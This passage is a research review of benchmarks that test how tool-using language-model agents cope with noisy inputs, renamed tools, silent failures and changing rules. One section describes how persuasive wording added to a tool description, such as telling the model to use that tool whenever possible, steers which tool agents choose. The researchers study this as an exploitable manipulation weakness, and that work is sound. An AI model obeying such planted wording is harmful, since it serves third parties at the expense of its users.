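| User's request | Indirect wording, distracting details, contradictory conditions | 77.3% |
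| Feedback on the run | Service failures, conflicting attempts, unreliable error labels | 68.8% |
| Tool output | Renamed or missing fields, stale values, competing results | 45.5% |

In the output tests, the agent calls a tool, receives an altered output and has to recover the original result. For example, in one clean task the agent has to find a metro route from a hotel to an exhibition, and the tool returns a distance of 9 km and a time of 22 minutes. A perturbed version might rename the field that holds the time, or leave it out, while the answer key still requires both figures.

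Missing information was by far the hardest type, with an average success rate of 14.2%. To check whether these tasks were still solvable, Zheng and colleagues had an annotator judge 60 altered outputs, 20 at each severity. The annotator found the answer at least partly recoverable from all 20 mild outputs, 14 medium ones and seven severe ones. Only one of the 48 severe tasks in the experiment was ever solved by any model. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the failures do not come from systematically unrecoverable tasks. That holds for the mild cases, but 13 of the 20 severe outputs no longer contained the answer, and a partly recoverable answer may still fail a scorer that requires the whole result. In those cases, an agent that honestly reported the missing information would score zero.

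Removing this type raises average success on changed outputs from 45.5% to about 56%. That is still the lowest of the four families, so the unsolvable tasks affect the size of the loss but not the ranking.

On longer tasks, too, tool outputs seem to matter more than the user's words. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes common problems from logs of conversations between users and agents and adds them to existing benchmarks, including *τ²-Bench* and VitaBench, which also simulates users. Its "user noise" includes ambiguous, contradictory and irrelevant instructions, and its "tool noise" includes failed calls and incomplete, false, misleading or overlong outputs.

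Wang and colleagues used a language model to write the noise, and tuned its instructions to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, while keeping the tasks solvable. They then used the same instructions for all 24 models, which makes the comparison fairer. Because the noise was chosen for its harm, the test is close to an attack, and the average relative loss of 20.8% reflects noise that may be worse than what agents would meet in ordinary use.

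Averaging the published scores on *τ²-Bench* gives a loss of about 7 points from user noise and 22 from tool noise. On VitaBench, the losses are about 8 and 10 points. Wang and colleagues say tool noise is more damaging because a model can often repair a badly worded request from its general knowledge, while a tool's output may be its only evidence about the state of the world. They also found that noise in the middle of a run usually did more harm than noise near the beginning or end. They suggest that by the middle, agents act more decisively on what they have read and are more likely to accept false information.

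However, the most damaging kind of tool noise was the failed call, which belongs to the transition channel. Incomplete outputs did relatively little harm, whereas in *ToolRobustBench* missing information did the most. This is probably because an agent in a long task can often call another tool or ask the user, while *ToolRobustBench* requires it to answer from the altered output.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

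Changed observations lowered scores by only 3 points in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, while changed tool outputs lowered them by 52 points in *ToolRobustBench*. Both results can be correct, because Zhou and colleagues altered requests and descriptions in these tests but left the tools' outputs alone. An agent can still work out that "refnud" means "refund", but it can't recover a travel time that is missing from a route record by reading the record more carefully.

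The two benchmarks roughly agree where they change the same thing. Vaguer tool descriptions lowered success in *ToolRobustBench* by about 5 points, from 97.9% to 92.7%. The 21-point loss from changed requests is larger than Zhou and colleagues' result, but those changes went beyond rewording and included missing details and contradictory conditions.

The scoring also differs. Zhou and colleagues score only the call in their observation tests, so an agent could pass all of them and still misread every output.

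### A stale record

The agent has no way to notice some observation changes. Suppose a customer asks the online shop to refund the $54.04 water bottle, which an employee has already refunded. The order tool returns an old copy of the record that has the usual format, no date and no sign of the refund. The order and the shop's policy are the same as in the clean run, where the record shows the refund and the right action is to refuse a second one. The right action is therefore still to refuse, by the definition of an observation shift.

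When the record is stale, the agent reads exactly what it would read if the customer had never received a refund, in which case it should pay, so it cannot treat the two cases differently. If it pays with probability r after reading this record, it is right with probability r when the record is true and 1 − r when the record is stale. These probabilities add up to 1, so any improvement on stale records lowers accuracy on true ones by the same amount. If a test included only the stale case, an agent could score well by distrusting everything it reads.

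The definition must therefore also require that the agent can find out which action is right. A second tool that reads the live payment ledger would be enough. The best action then depends on how often records are stale and what a check costs. If 2% of such records omit an earlier refund, paying without a check loses an average of 0.02 × $54.04, or about $1.08, per request, so a ten-cent check is worthwhile. If only one record in a thousand is stale, the expected loss is about five cents, and checking every request costs more than it saves. A benchmark that requires the check has to give the agent some information about these odds or include a sign that this record may be stale.

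If an agent can't check what it observes, it might sensibly pay and accept the occasional loss, or pass expensive cases to a person. If a scorer marks payment as an error based on the true state, which the agent couldn't see, the score reflects bad luck as well as bad judgement.

*ToolRobustBench* includes stale values in two families, as corrupted values in the tool-output family and as a mixture of stale and fresh fragments in the runtime family. Zheng and colleagues recommend that tools state where their data came from and how old it is. If the order record had a date, the agent could see that the copy was two days old and look up the payment before refunding the bottle again. If the agent failed because it ignored the date, its developer could fix that.

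## Changed tools

A tool shift occurs when the available tools, or their names, descriptions or parameters, differ from those the agent has seen before. In the decision process, the set of actions, A, changes, and the agent learns of the change by reading a new list of tools. The refund agent's return tool could change in five ways.

| Change | Example | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New name | "return_item" becomes "start_refund" | Write the new name |
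| Rewritten description | "Refund a delivered item" becomes "Reimburse a fulfilled order line" | Recognise the same tool |
| Added distractor | A tool that gives store credit joins the list | Keep choosing the return tool |
| Removed tool | The return tool disappears | Find another route, or tell the customer there is none |
| Changed parameters | The tool takes a list of items instead of one | Write the arguments in the new form |

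A lasting change to a tool's parameters can do more damage than a change to its name, because the old call may still run. If a payment tool switches from dollars to cents, an agent that still enters 54 for a $54 refund will refund 54 cents and get no error. Zhou and colleagues count a reworded tool description as a changed observation because the tool still accepts the same calls, but the description also influences which tool an agent picks.

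### A test that changes only the names

Developers often improve a small model by training it on recorded runs of a stronger one, which is called trajectory fine-tuning. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether the small model learns what each tool does or only learns to reproduce the names and formats in the recordings. Both raise the score on the original benchmark, so the score alone cannot distinguish them.

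Their test puts a wrapper, a thin layer of software, between the agent and the environment. In a simulated web shop, it works as follows:

1. The wrapper replaces the old action names in the instructions and in all later messages. "Search" becomes "find" and "click" becomes "press", while the descriptions of what the actions do stay.
2. The agent reads the new list and chooses a shirt size by writing "press[xx-large]".
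3. The wrapper translates this back into "click[xx-large]" and sends it to the server, which responds as it always did.
4. If the agent writes "click[xx-large]" instead, the wrapper returns an error that gives the new name, and the server never receives the call.

The tasks and the environment's behaviour stay the same, so an agent that understands the descriptions should do about as well as before. An agent that memorised the interface keeps writing "click". In one published run, an agent wrote "click" again straight after receiving an error message with the instruction to use "press". The fourth step is essential because a wrapper that accepted both names would let the memorising agent pass.

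Gu and colleagues run every task with two sets of new names. The first set contains synonyms, which several reviewers checked for equivalent meaning. The second contains meaningless labels such as "z1" and "z2", so the agent has to rely on the descriptions.

### Results on AgentBench and AgentGym

The test covers 16 environments from two collections of interactive tasks, AgentBench and AgentGym. On AgentBench, Gu and colleagues tested three AgentLM models, which other researchers had fine-tuned on runs from the same benchmark. In AgentBench's web shop, they scored between 50 and 61 with the original names and below 5 when the names were replaced with either synonyms or meaningless labels. GPT-3.5's score rose from 46 to 56 with synonyms and to 51 with meaningless labels.

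AgentLM and GPT-3.5 differ in much more than their training on AgentBench. The AgentGym experiment gives a better comparison, because Gu and colleagues tested four models before and after fine-tuning them. The table shows the scores for one model, Qwen3-8B, with the scores for the two sets of new names averaged.

| Environment | Before, old names | Before, new names | After, old names | After, new names |
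|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 10.8 | 13.9 | 86.4 | 82.6 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 60.1 | 53.0 | 86.2 | 63.3 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 46.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 |

In WebShop, fine-tuning raised the score by 76 points with the old names and by 69 with the new ones. In SciWorld, the gain shrank from 26 points to 10. In ALFWorld, fine-tuning raised the score by 5 points with the old names but lowered it by more than 12 with the new ones. A developer who expected the names to change would have done better not to fine-tune the model for ALFWorld, and the same is true of two of the other three models.

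Counts of rejected calls support the explanation that the models had memorised names. When SciWorld's names were replaced with synonyms, Qwen3-8B almost never used an old name before fine-tuning, but did so 3.7 times per task after it. For Gemma3-4B, the smallest model, the count rose from 0.15 to 13 per task. Models can also pick up such habits from general training. In an environment where agents write database queries, the test changed the label in front of each query from "sql" to "query". Gemma3-4B used the old label nearly seven times per task even before fine-tuning.

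Gu and colleagues also measured preference directly by offering the old names and the synonyms side by side, with both working. For each of K tasks, they counted the calls under old names, n_old, and new names, n_new, and calculated

IR = exp[(1/K) Σ log((n_old + α)/(n_new + α))]

This "interface reliance" is the geometric mean of the ratios, and α, normally 1, avoids division by zero. A value of 1 means no preference. The geometric mean keeps a single long task from dominating. If an agent makes one call under a new name in one task and 20 under old names in another, the ratios are 0.5 and 21, which have an ordinary average of 10.75 but a geometric mean of about 3.2. Gu and colleagues ran everything twice, swapping which set of names came first, to cancel any effect of position. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's interface reliance from 0.53 to 2.65 in SciWorld and from 1.00 to 1.42 in ALFWorld.

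Memorised names alone may not explain the most dramatic result. In AgentBench's web shop, where the AgentLM models lost almost all of their score, the two that took this test had values of 1.00 and 0.93 on the same measure. Such values indicate no attachment to the old names, although very few calls of either kind would also give a value near 1. GPT-5-mini, which Gu and colleagues did not fine-tune, fell from 36 to about 1 in this shop when the names were meaningless, but hardly fell when they were synonyms. In AgentGym's version of the shop, it fell from 22 to about 7 with either set of names, though it never used an old name. Something besides memorised names must have lowered its AgentGym score, and may have contributed to the AgentLM collapse too.

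It is less clear why training produces memorisation in some environments and not others. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on names when it has to learn many tools from limited examples. This fits the table, since WebShop has 2 actions, ALFWorld 13 and SciWorld 26, but the AgentLM models failed in a shopping environment that also had only 2 actions.

The amount of training also matters. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through a set of AgentBench runs, its score on database tasks first rose with the old names and fell with the new ones. Later passes narrowed the gap. In a similar training run on SciWorld, the gap remained at the end. A developer who chooses the version of a model with the best score with the old names could therefore choose one that depends heavily on those exact names.

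### More tools to choose from

An agent's list of tools usually grows as a product develops. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) tested the effect of this growth on 200 single-turn requests from BFCL. For each request, one language model wrote several related requests, and another wrote a tool for each one. For example, a request for the most points scored in a single basketball game led to a new tool for finding the most points scored in a career. A filter then removed any tool that duplicated the original. The average list grew from 2.7 tools to 5.6.

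In a separate condition, the agents kept the original tools, but a language model rephrased the requests. Eight of the nine models lost 1 to 7.5 points with the larger toolkit and 7 to 17.5 points with rephrased requests. The ninth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is left out here because its published results repeat GPT-4o-mini's scores next to different percentages, which looks like a misprint.

That ranking is weak evidence about the agents. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70% to 90% of the errors on rephrased requests came from argument values that did not match the answer key. When a request contained "Miami, FL", agents copied it, but the key accepted only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". The researchers conclude that most of these failures come from the scoring and propose comparing meanings instead of exact text.

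They regard the failures with larger toolkits as real, and these do include wrong tools and invented arguments, but one of their examples is debatable. Asked for Manchester United's Premier League ranking, an agent called a new tool that returns the whole league table instead of the tool for a single team. The table contains the answer, so the agent could have read it off in a longer run. The filter removed tools that worked identically to the original, but not tools that could answer the request in another way.

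In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) compared several tool changes by testing a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the same 300 conversations with each change. They use "interface drift" to mean changes to a tool's text that don't affect what the tool does.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with outdated examples or marketing language | 76.0% | 74.7% | 4 |
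| Renamed and reordered parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% | 2 |
| One added distractor | 75.7% | 71.0% | 14 |
| All of these | 76.3% | 71.3% | 15 |

Clean accuracy varied by three tasks between runs that should have been identical, so the first two losses could easily be chance. The loss from the distractor is larger, but part of it may come from the task being harder. Every clean task in this set offers only one tool, so the model has to choose between tools only when the distractor is added.

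On 200 BFCL tasks with three distractors and more changes to the text, Qwen3.5-9B failed 45 that it had previously solved. In all 45, its call was invalid or incomplete, often because it gave no tool name, so a program could detect the failure without access to the right answer. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built a repair layer that checks each call against the current tool list and sends the specific errors back to the model. It recovered 33 of the 45, while rerunning the same prompt barely helped. With Llama 4 Scout, the repair layer recovered only 1 of 11 failures. GPT-4o-mini needed little repair, as its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%. How much an agent loses when its tools change therefore depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

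### How wording and order sway the choice

An agent can complete every task and still change which tools it uses. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) took BFCL tasks with one tool and added a copy that did the same thing. The tools' names differed only in a final "1" or "2". Since either tool gives the right result, the experiment measures which one the agent prefers.

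When the descriptions were identical too, GPT-4.1 made a correct call to the first tool in 80.2% of tasks and to the second in 13.6%. It sometimes called both. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never made a correct call to the second. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran each later comparison with the tools in both orders.

They then edited the description of one copy. When they added a sentence that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and told the model to use it whenever possible, GPT-4.1's correct usage rate was 78.3% for the edited tool and 10.5% for the original. GPT-4.1 still solved 78.9% of the tasks, compared with 81.0% when the descriptions were identical. A claim that the tool was "actively maintained" had a similar effect on GPT-4.1 and a stronger one on o4-mini, which chose the edited tool in 83.8% of tasks and the original in 1.7%. Adding a usage example, which is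 useful information rather than advertising, had much less effect on GPT-4.1, with rates of 47.3% for the edited tool and 41.9% for the original.

A company that adds such claims to win traffic is manipulating the agent, and Faghih and colleagues treat the effect as an exploitable weakness. An ordinary documentation update could have the same effect by accident. If the shop's two payment providers charge different fees, a new sentence in one description could move thousands of refunds to the more expensive provider without changing the success rate. A test of rewritten descriptions should therefore record which tool the agent used as well as whether the task succeeded.

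### Two tools with the same name

Suppose the shop's agent finds two tools called "refund". One takes an order number and an item number and refunds purchases made through the shop's own checkout. The other takes a transaction number and an amount and refunds purchases made through a new payment provider. A customer wants to return a water bottle, and her order record shows that she paid through the shop's checkout.

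The agent can work out which tool is right from the descriptions and the record. It can also make its choice clear in the call, because "refund" with an order number and an item number fits only one tool. A scorer can therefore fairly count it as a mistake if the agent sends a transaction number.

Now suppose the scaffold sends every call named "refund" to whichever tool registered last. The agent writes the same correct call, but it goes to the new provider's tool. No agent could avoid this by choosing better, because the scaffold checks only the call's name. The developer has to fix it, for example by putting the provider's name in front of each tool's name.

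The agent also cannot tell which tool is right if both take an order number and an item number, neither has a description, and it cannot find out how the customer paid. As with a stale record that looks current, it sees the same text whichever tool is right, so it can only guess. If each tool is right half the time, even a very capable agent will average 50%.

A test that always lists the correct tool in the same position could hide an agent's habit of choosing the first of two identical tools. Such an agent would score 100% if the correct tool were always first and 0% if it were always second. Varying the order would remove this bias from the scores, but the agent would still have to guess. A fair task needs a clue to the correct tool, such as a payment method in the order record and a provider's name in each tool's description.

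One of the duplicate tools that Zhou and colleagues use has the correct description but the wrong parameters, so the agent can tell it from the original only by its parameters. This works if the request supplies values for the original's parameters and not for the copy's. If the request supplies values for both, it is arbitrary for the answer key to list the original as the correct choice.

### Do interfaces really change?

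Renaming tools with labels like "z1" helps diagnose whether an agent reads the tool descriptions. But no company would give its tools such names, so a drop in performance on this test does not predict a similar drop in deployment.

Synonyms and new parameters are more realistic, because companies do make such changes to their tools. Chattopadhyay and colleagues examined 11 change log entries, dated 2022 to 2026, from the payments company Stripe and the note-taking software company Notion. Six matched the study's changes to documentation, examples or parameters. In July 2025, for instance, Stripe renamed a parameter that controls when businesses receive their money. Three resembled the study's added distractors, because the company had added or merged neighbouring tools. The other two were larger reorganisations that the study did not try to imitate.

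The 11 entries show that interfaces change, but not how often, because they don't cover everything the two companies changed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also cite research on how web services number their versions, but they don't take a rate of change from it. Their audit supports tests of new parameters and descriptions better than a test that renames every action at once. They did not test some realistic changes, such as a parameter that starts accepting a narrower range of values.

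Even rare changes can matter because a new parameter affects every call to the tool until somebody adapts the agent, whereas a timeout affects only one call. If a tool changes twice a year and the shop takes a week to notice each time, the agent works with an unfamiliar interface for 14 days, or about 4% of the year. An agent that loses 30 points on those days loses a little over 1 point averaged over the year, but nearly a third of all requests that use the tool may newly fail during those two weeks.

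Once the shop has noticed a new name, the fix is easy. A wrapper like the one in the renaming test can work in reverse, showing the agent the old name and sending the server the new one. The wrapper can't help if the tool now requires a reason for each return, because only the customer knows the reason and the agent has to ask.

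## Changed transitions: tool failures and altered rules

A transition shift occurs when an action no longer has the effect it used to have in the same state. The return tool, which used to change an order's status, may now time out, or it may report success and change nothing. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, write the clean transition function as P₀ and the altered one as Pₕ, so that

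Pₕ(s′ | s, a) ≠ P₀(s′ | s, a)

for some state s and action a. They hold the agent's policy fixed and measure how far its expected reward falls between the two environments. If a finished task earns 1 and a failed task 0, this fall is the robustness gap.

Whether an outage fits the definition depends on what the state includes. If the state records whether the payment service is running, an outage changes the state rather than the transition function. Either way, the agent observes that a call that used to work now has a different result.

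### Four properties of a failure

Tool failures differ in whether they give a signal, how long they last, whether another tool can do the job, and how much of the run they affect.

| Property | Easier case | Harder case | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Announced: the return tool responds with "server error" | Silent: it responds with "return requested", but the order has not changed | Whether the agent has to discover the failure |
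| Duration | Passing: the next call works | Permanent: every call fails | Whether a retry can help |
| Alternative | Another tool can issue the refund | No other tool can | Whether the agent can switch |
| Extent | One step: only the order lookup fails | Throughout: any call may fail | How often the agent has to recover |

The agent should retry a tool after a temporary failure, switch to another tool after a permanent one, and hand the case to a person if no other tool can do the job. If a tool fails without reporting an error, the agent first has to notice the failure, for example from a negative price or an order status that hasn't changed.

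A single error message rarely reveals how long a failure will last. Suppose that 20% of the return tool's failures are permanent, and that each retry of a passing one works half the time. After n failed retries, the probability that the failure is permanent is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ)

which is one third after one failed retry, one half after two and two thirds after three. Switching to a second tool therefore becomes more attractive with every failed attempt, but the best moment to switch depends on the tool and on the cost of a retry. After a timeout that cost can be high, because the refund may have gone through, and the customer would then receive it twice.

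### Retry, switch or stop

If a test draws its faults at random, its scores mix skill with luck, as Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, point out. An agent that retries everything looks robust when the fault happens to clear, and an agent that makes a sensible retry looks fragile when the fault happens to persist. Chen and colleagues, who work at Amazon, therefore decide in advance what each run will require. Their software sits between the agent and the tools of an existing benchmark and assigns each run to one of three scenarios:

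- Retry: every tool on the original path remains available, apart from passing faults.
- Switch: the software blocks one of several equivalent tools for the whole run, so the agent has to use another.
- Stop: the software blocks every path to a solution, and the agent should pass the task to a person.

In addition to these scenarios, each call to an unblocked tool has a 40% chance of a random fault, with at most five faults per run and at most two in a row on the same tool. Six of the nine fault types, including timeouts, rate limits and invalid credentials, are announced, and the call never runs. With the three silent types, the call runs normally, but the agent reads an incomplete, outdated or false result. By a strict definition, these three are observation shifts.

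Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks from *τ²-Bench*, its extensions and BFCL. Faults lowered the model's score in 69 of the 70 comparisons, by 1.8 to 46.7 points. Qwen3-4B, a small model, lost the most, falling from 71.9% to 25.2% on one set of retail tasks. The one improvement was 6 points on a set of 50 airline tasks, a difference of three tasks. Models with similar accuracy without faults sometimes lost very different amounts. On the retail tasks of *τ²-Bench*, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 64.9% to 56.1%, while GLM-4.7 fell from 60.5% to 29.8%.

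None of the 70 comparisons measures whether agents stop when they should. The underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly, so Chen and colleagues used the blocked scenario only in training. The comparisons also use each benchmark's ordinary tools, which limits agents' opportunities to switch tools. In a separate test on 402 retail tasks with faults, Qwen3-4B completed 20.1% with the ordinary tools and 31.9% after Chen and colleagues added five alternative tools.

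This model struggled even with the simplest recovery. In one setting, no tool had two random faults in a row, so immediately retrying an unblocked tool always worked. The model still completed only 23.9% of the tasks, compared with about 64% in clean runs. Retrying was also safer in these tests than in real use, because an announced fault always prevents the call from running. An agent that repeats a refund after a timeout, without checking whether the first one went through, therefore never pays twice.

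### Announced and silent failures

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that varies a fault's signal and duration separately. It has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, and the agent attempts each task in one clean run and four perturbed runs. The designers choose in advance where the fault occurs. If several tools can do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent picks first, so no agent can avoid it by luck. A passing fault affects only the first call to the tool, and a permanent fault affects every call. The agent has 25 steps.

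Zhu and colleagues count a recovery when an agent that encountered the fault retried, switched or stopped as the situation required, whether or not it finished the task. The table gives average recovery rates for nine recent models whose instructions included a warning that tools might fail.

| | Passing | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

When faults were not announced, the agents' recovery rate was 54 points lower for temporary faults and 21 points lower for permanent ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to a floor effect, because agents recovered from so few permanent faults even when these were announced that the rate had less room to fall.

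Warning Claude Sonnet 4.6 that tools could fail made a large difference. It completed 77% of the tasks in clean runs. With a temporary, announced fault, it completed 49% without the warning and 75.5% with it. With a temporary, silent fault, it completed 6% without the warning and 28% with it. Warned runs handled error messages well but still accepted most false results.

A flaw in ToolMaze's scaffold may have affected these scores. According to *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), when a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the scaffold ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the conversation. The model then continued as if all the calls had run. This unplanned silent failure would lower scores most for models that often wrote several calls at once. The flaw is unlikely to explain the difference between announced and silent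 faults, because the same scaffold ran both.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also held the failing tools fixed and changed only how they failed. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent starts without a list of tools, so it has to search for them, and it needs at least five calls to reach the answer. In the perturbed runs, the search returns broken substitutes for some of the tools the agent needs, but at least one working path to the answer always remains. For example, if the agent looks for a tool that gives the status of a refund, the substitute may return "endpoint unavailable", give the status as "tuna", or look up the status of the order instead.

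All four models in this comparison had their lowest accuracy when failures were silent. Agents also tried to reuse values from unreliable tools more often when failures were silent. The benchmark's software rejected 12.0% of calls for this reason, compared with 9.7% when failures were announced. These rejections probably limited the damage, since they kept false values from spreading as far through the task as they might in a real shop.

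GPT-5.4 had the steepest fall in *PlanBench-XL*. It solved 51.9% of the tasks with nothing blocked, about 30% when one path remained, and 11.4% when the remaining path was the longest. The last figure reflects task length as well as the response to failure, because leaving only the longest path makes the task longer, and accuracy generally fell with length even when nothing was blocked. A control run in which the long path was the only one from the start, with no broken tools in the search results, would separate the two effects. The failed runs give better evidence of poor recovery. In 71% of the cases where an agent in a blocked run made a call that brought it no closer to the answer, it had already found a tool that would have helped.

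Chen and colleagues found the opposite. Qwen3-4B completed 21% to 34% of tasks under their silent faults, depending on the type of fault, but only 6% to 15% under announced ones. A run could contain several types, so these figures do not isolate the effect of any one type. The most likely explanation is that their silent faults leave the tool working. If the tool for returns changes the order correctly and only its reply is wrong, the final database can still be right. In ToolMaze, by contrast, a false response replaces the tool's work altogether, and in *PlanBench-XL* the agent needs the missing value for its next call. Silent faults are therefore most damaging when the task depends on what the tool failed to do or report.

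The silent failures in these tests may also be easier to spot than many real ones. A refund status of "tuna" is obviously wrong, as is the negative stock count that Zhu and colleagues give as an example, but a stale order record can look normal.

### Diagnosis or persistence

An agent might fail to recover because it doesn't understand what went wrong or because it gives up too early. Tian and colleagues tried to separate these causes with ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks. Each task has one of five problems: documentation that no longer matches the tool, a call that gets garbled on its way to the tool, a crash or timeout, an output in an unexpected format, or sources that conflict. Software ran a recovery path for each candidate task to check that it led to the right answer. The best of the 12 models tested, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks.

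That score alone doesn't measure how much accuracy the models lost, because there is no matching run with working tools. On a sample of 200 tasks, Tian and colleagues also ran five models with working tools, and the models scored roughly 35 to 50 points higher. When a model failed a perturbed task, giving it a short description of the problem raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, while giving it ten more rounds without a description raised accuracy by only 3.5 to 11.5 points.

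Both kinds of help came only after a program had found the answer to be wrong, a signal that a deployed agent would not have. The gains are therefore larger than a shop could expect in practice. But because both kinds of help had this advantage, the difference between them is still good evidence that diagnosis was the main problem. Agents were already persistent, since they retried the same tool after the first failed call in 44% to 76% of runs, and the rate was high for both strong and weak models.

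Liu, Lin and colleagues found a similar result. Whenever an agent in a blocked run was about to stop with a wrong answer, they told it to keep exploring, up to five times. Most models improved by less than 5 points.

### Rules that change during a session

A tool can also change its behaviour permanently while the agent is using it. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agent handles 90 scheduling requests in one session, with three groups of tools that all do the same job. Only one group works reliably at a time, and the reliable group changes after turns 15, 40 and 65. The tools' names and descriptions stay the same. Failed calls return a failure message, but the agent gets no notice that the reliable group has changed.

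After turn 40, the session splits into three branches that share the same history. In one, the second group remains reliable. In another, the first group becomes reliable again, and in the last, the third group works for the first time. The table shows the share of turns after the split in which each agent completed the work, averaged over 16 runs.

| Model | No change | Return to the first group | Change to a new group |
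|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Because the branches share a history, the difference between the first and last columns isolates the effect of the change. The difference ranges from 11 points for GPT-5.5 to 41 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

GPT-5.5 did well partly because it spread its calls. After the change to a new group, it used all three groups in about half of its turns. Spreading calls is harmless when looking up a calendar, but an agent that sent a refund through every tool could pay the customer more than once. Ye therefore also measures the share of calls that go to the reliable group after each change and multiplies these shares together. An agent that always calls all three groups equally has a share of one third each time, so it scores 1/9,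 or 0.11, after two changes, even if it completes every task.

On this measure, GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 with its ordinary instructions. When Ye told it to reuse the last tool that worked and to switch groups after a failure, it scored 0.86. The same instruction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 0.38 to 0.74 but barely changed the other two models' scores. The stronger models could follow the rule but did not adopt it without being told.

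*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) also removes the tools' meaningful names and documentation, so agents have to learn what each tool does by trying it. Agents that had worked out the tools once did not adapt reliably when the tools' effects changed. Giving them a persistent memory reduced the build-up of errors, but they still could not infer the new effects efficiently.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in a game whose conditions change during play. The agent moves around a square grid, collects three pieces of a key and leaves through a door. It sees only the 25 cells around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. Moves sometimes fail. Every 25 steps the game's conditions change, which can make moves less reliable or increase the energy they use. Every 50 steps the game moves the agent to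 another cell, and at step 100 the agent's own abilities change.

With all of this enabled, the best result was 50%, by Gemini 3 Pro on the smallest grid. The best result on the largest grid was 38%. Qwen3-235B won one of its 150 games. The models' ranking varied with grid size, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute to how well each model's strategy suited the conditions. Chance could also explain the variation. Each percentage comes from 50 games, so the margin of error on the difference between two models is about ±20 points, which is larger than most of the differences among the four strongest models.

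The game's results are weak evidence about the effect of changing rules in particular. The main results combine noise, hidden information and changing conditions, with no clean runs for comparison. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested single factors, but with only five games per setting. Successful games by the four strongest models lasted 23 to 85 steps on average, so a typical success ended before the change at step 100. Some games may also have been impossible to win. By default, the map contains only two of the three key pieces. The third has to come from a hidden cell or from a special tile, which produces one only half the time even under the right conditions.

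### Why some studies find recovery and others collapse

In the Princeton study, most agents' performance dropped little or not at all when tools failed, and Gupta's small test also found success rates above 93% under each type of fault. Most of the studies in this table report much larger drops.

| Study | Faults that reach the agent | Signal | Room to recover | Models | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
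| Rabanser and colleagues | About 2% of calls | Mostly announced | Whole task | 15 commercial | 0 to 19% of clean accuracy |
| Zhou and colleagues | First call of every task | Announced | One more turn | 20 small open models and o4-mini | 29 points on average |
| Chen and colleagues | 40% of calls, at most five per run | Both | Whole conversation | 7 open | Up to 47 points |
| Zhu and colleagues | Chosen tools in every task | Each tested separately | 25 steps | 9 recent | None to 71 points |
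| Liu, Lin and colleagues | Chosen tools, throughout the run | Each tested separately | 100 turns | 4 in the main comparisons | Up to 41 points for GPT-5.4 |
| Tian and colleagues | One type of problem in every task | Both | Several steps | 5 with clean runs | About 35 to 50 points |

The fault rate explains much of the contrast. In the Princeton study, because of automatic retries, the agent saw faults in only about 2% of calls. If a task takes ten calls, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. Even an agent that failed after every fault would keep 82% of its clean accuracy, about the same as the lowest score in the study, 0.81. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how the agent handles the faults it sees.

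Chen and colleagues varied the rate directly, using Qwen3-4B and the same 402 retail tasks. Clean accuracy was about 64%.

| Chance of a fault per call | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53.2% | 11 points |
| 10% | 49.0% | 15 points |
| 20% | 35.3% | 29 points |
| 40% | 21.6% | 43 points |

If the loss kept shrinking in proportion to the rate below 5%, it would be about 4 points at a rate of 2%, close to what the Princeton group found. That is a rough extrapolation from a single small model, but the model and tasks were the same at every rate, so there is strong evidence that the rate itself matters.

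The evidence for signal and duration is also clear, because Zhu and colleagues varied both on the same tasks with the same models. Their results for temporary, announced faults match the Princeton result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 69.75% of the tasks in clean runs and 68% with such a fault, without any warning. The Princeton faults were mostly this mild, since each call failed independently of the last. Automatic retries work well for these faults, at least on lookups, which are safe to repeat. But software that retries only after an error message won't retry after a silent failure.

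Differences between models matter within each benchmark, as the results for MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-4.7 show, but they can't be the main reason the studies' results conflict. The Princeton study and ToolMaze both tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 had an overall robustness of at least 0.95 on both Princeton benchmarks, but its ToolMaze score fell from 70% in clean runs to an average of 31% across the four kinds of fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ToolMaze score fell from 71% to 26%.

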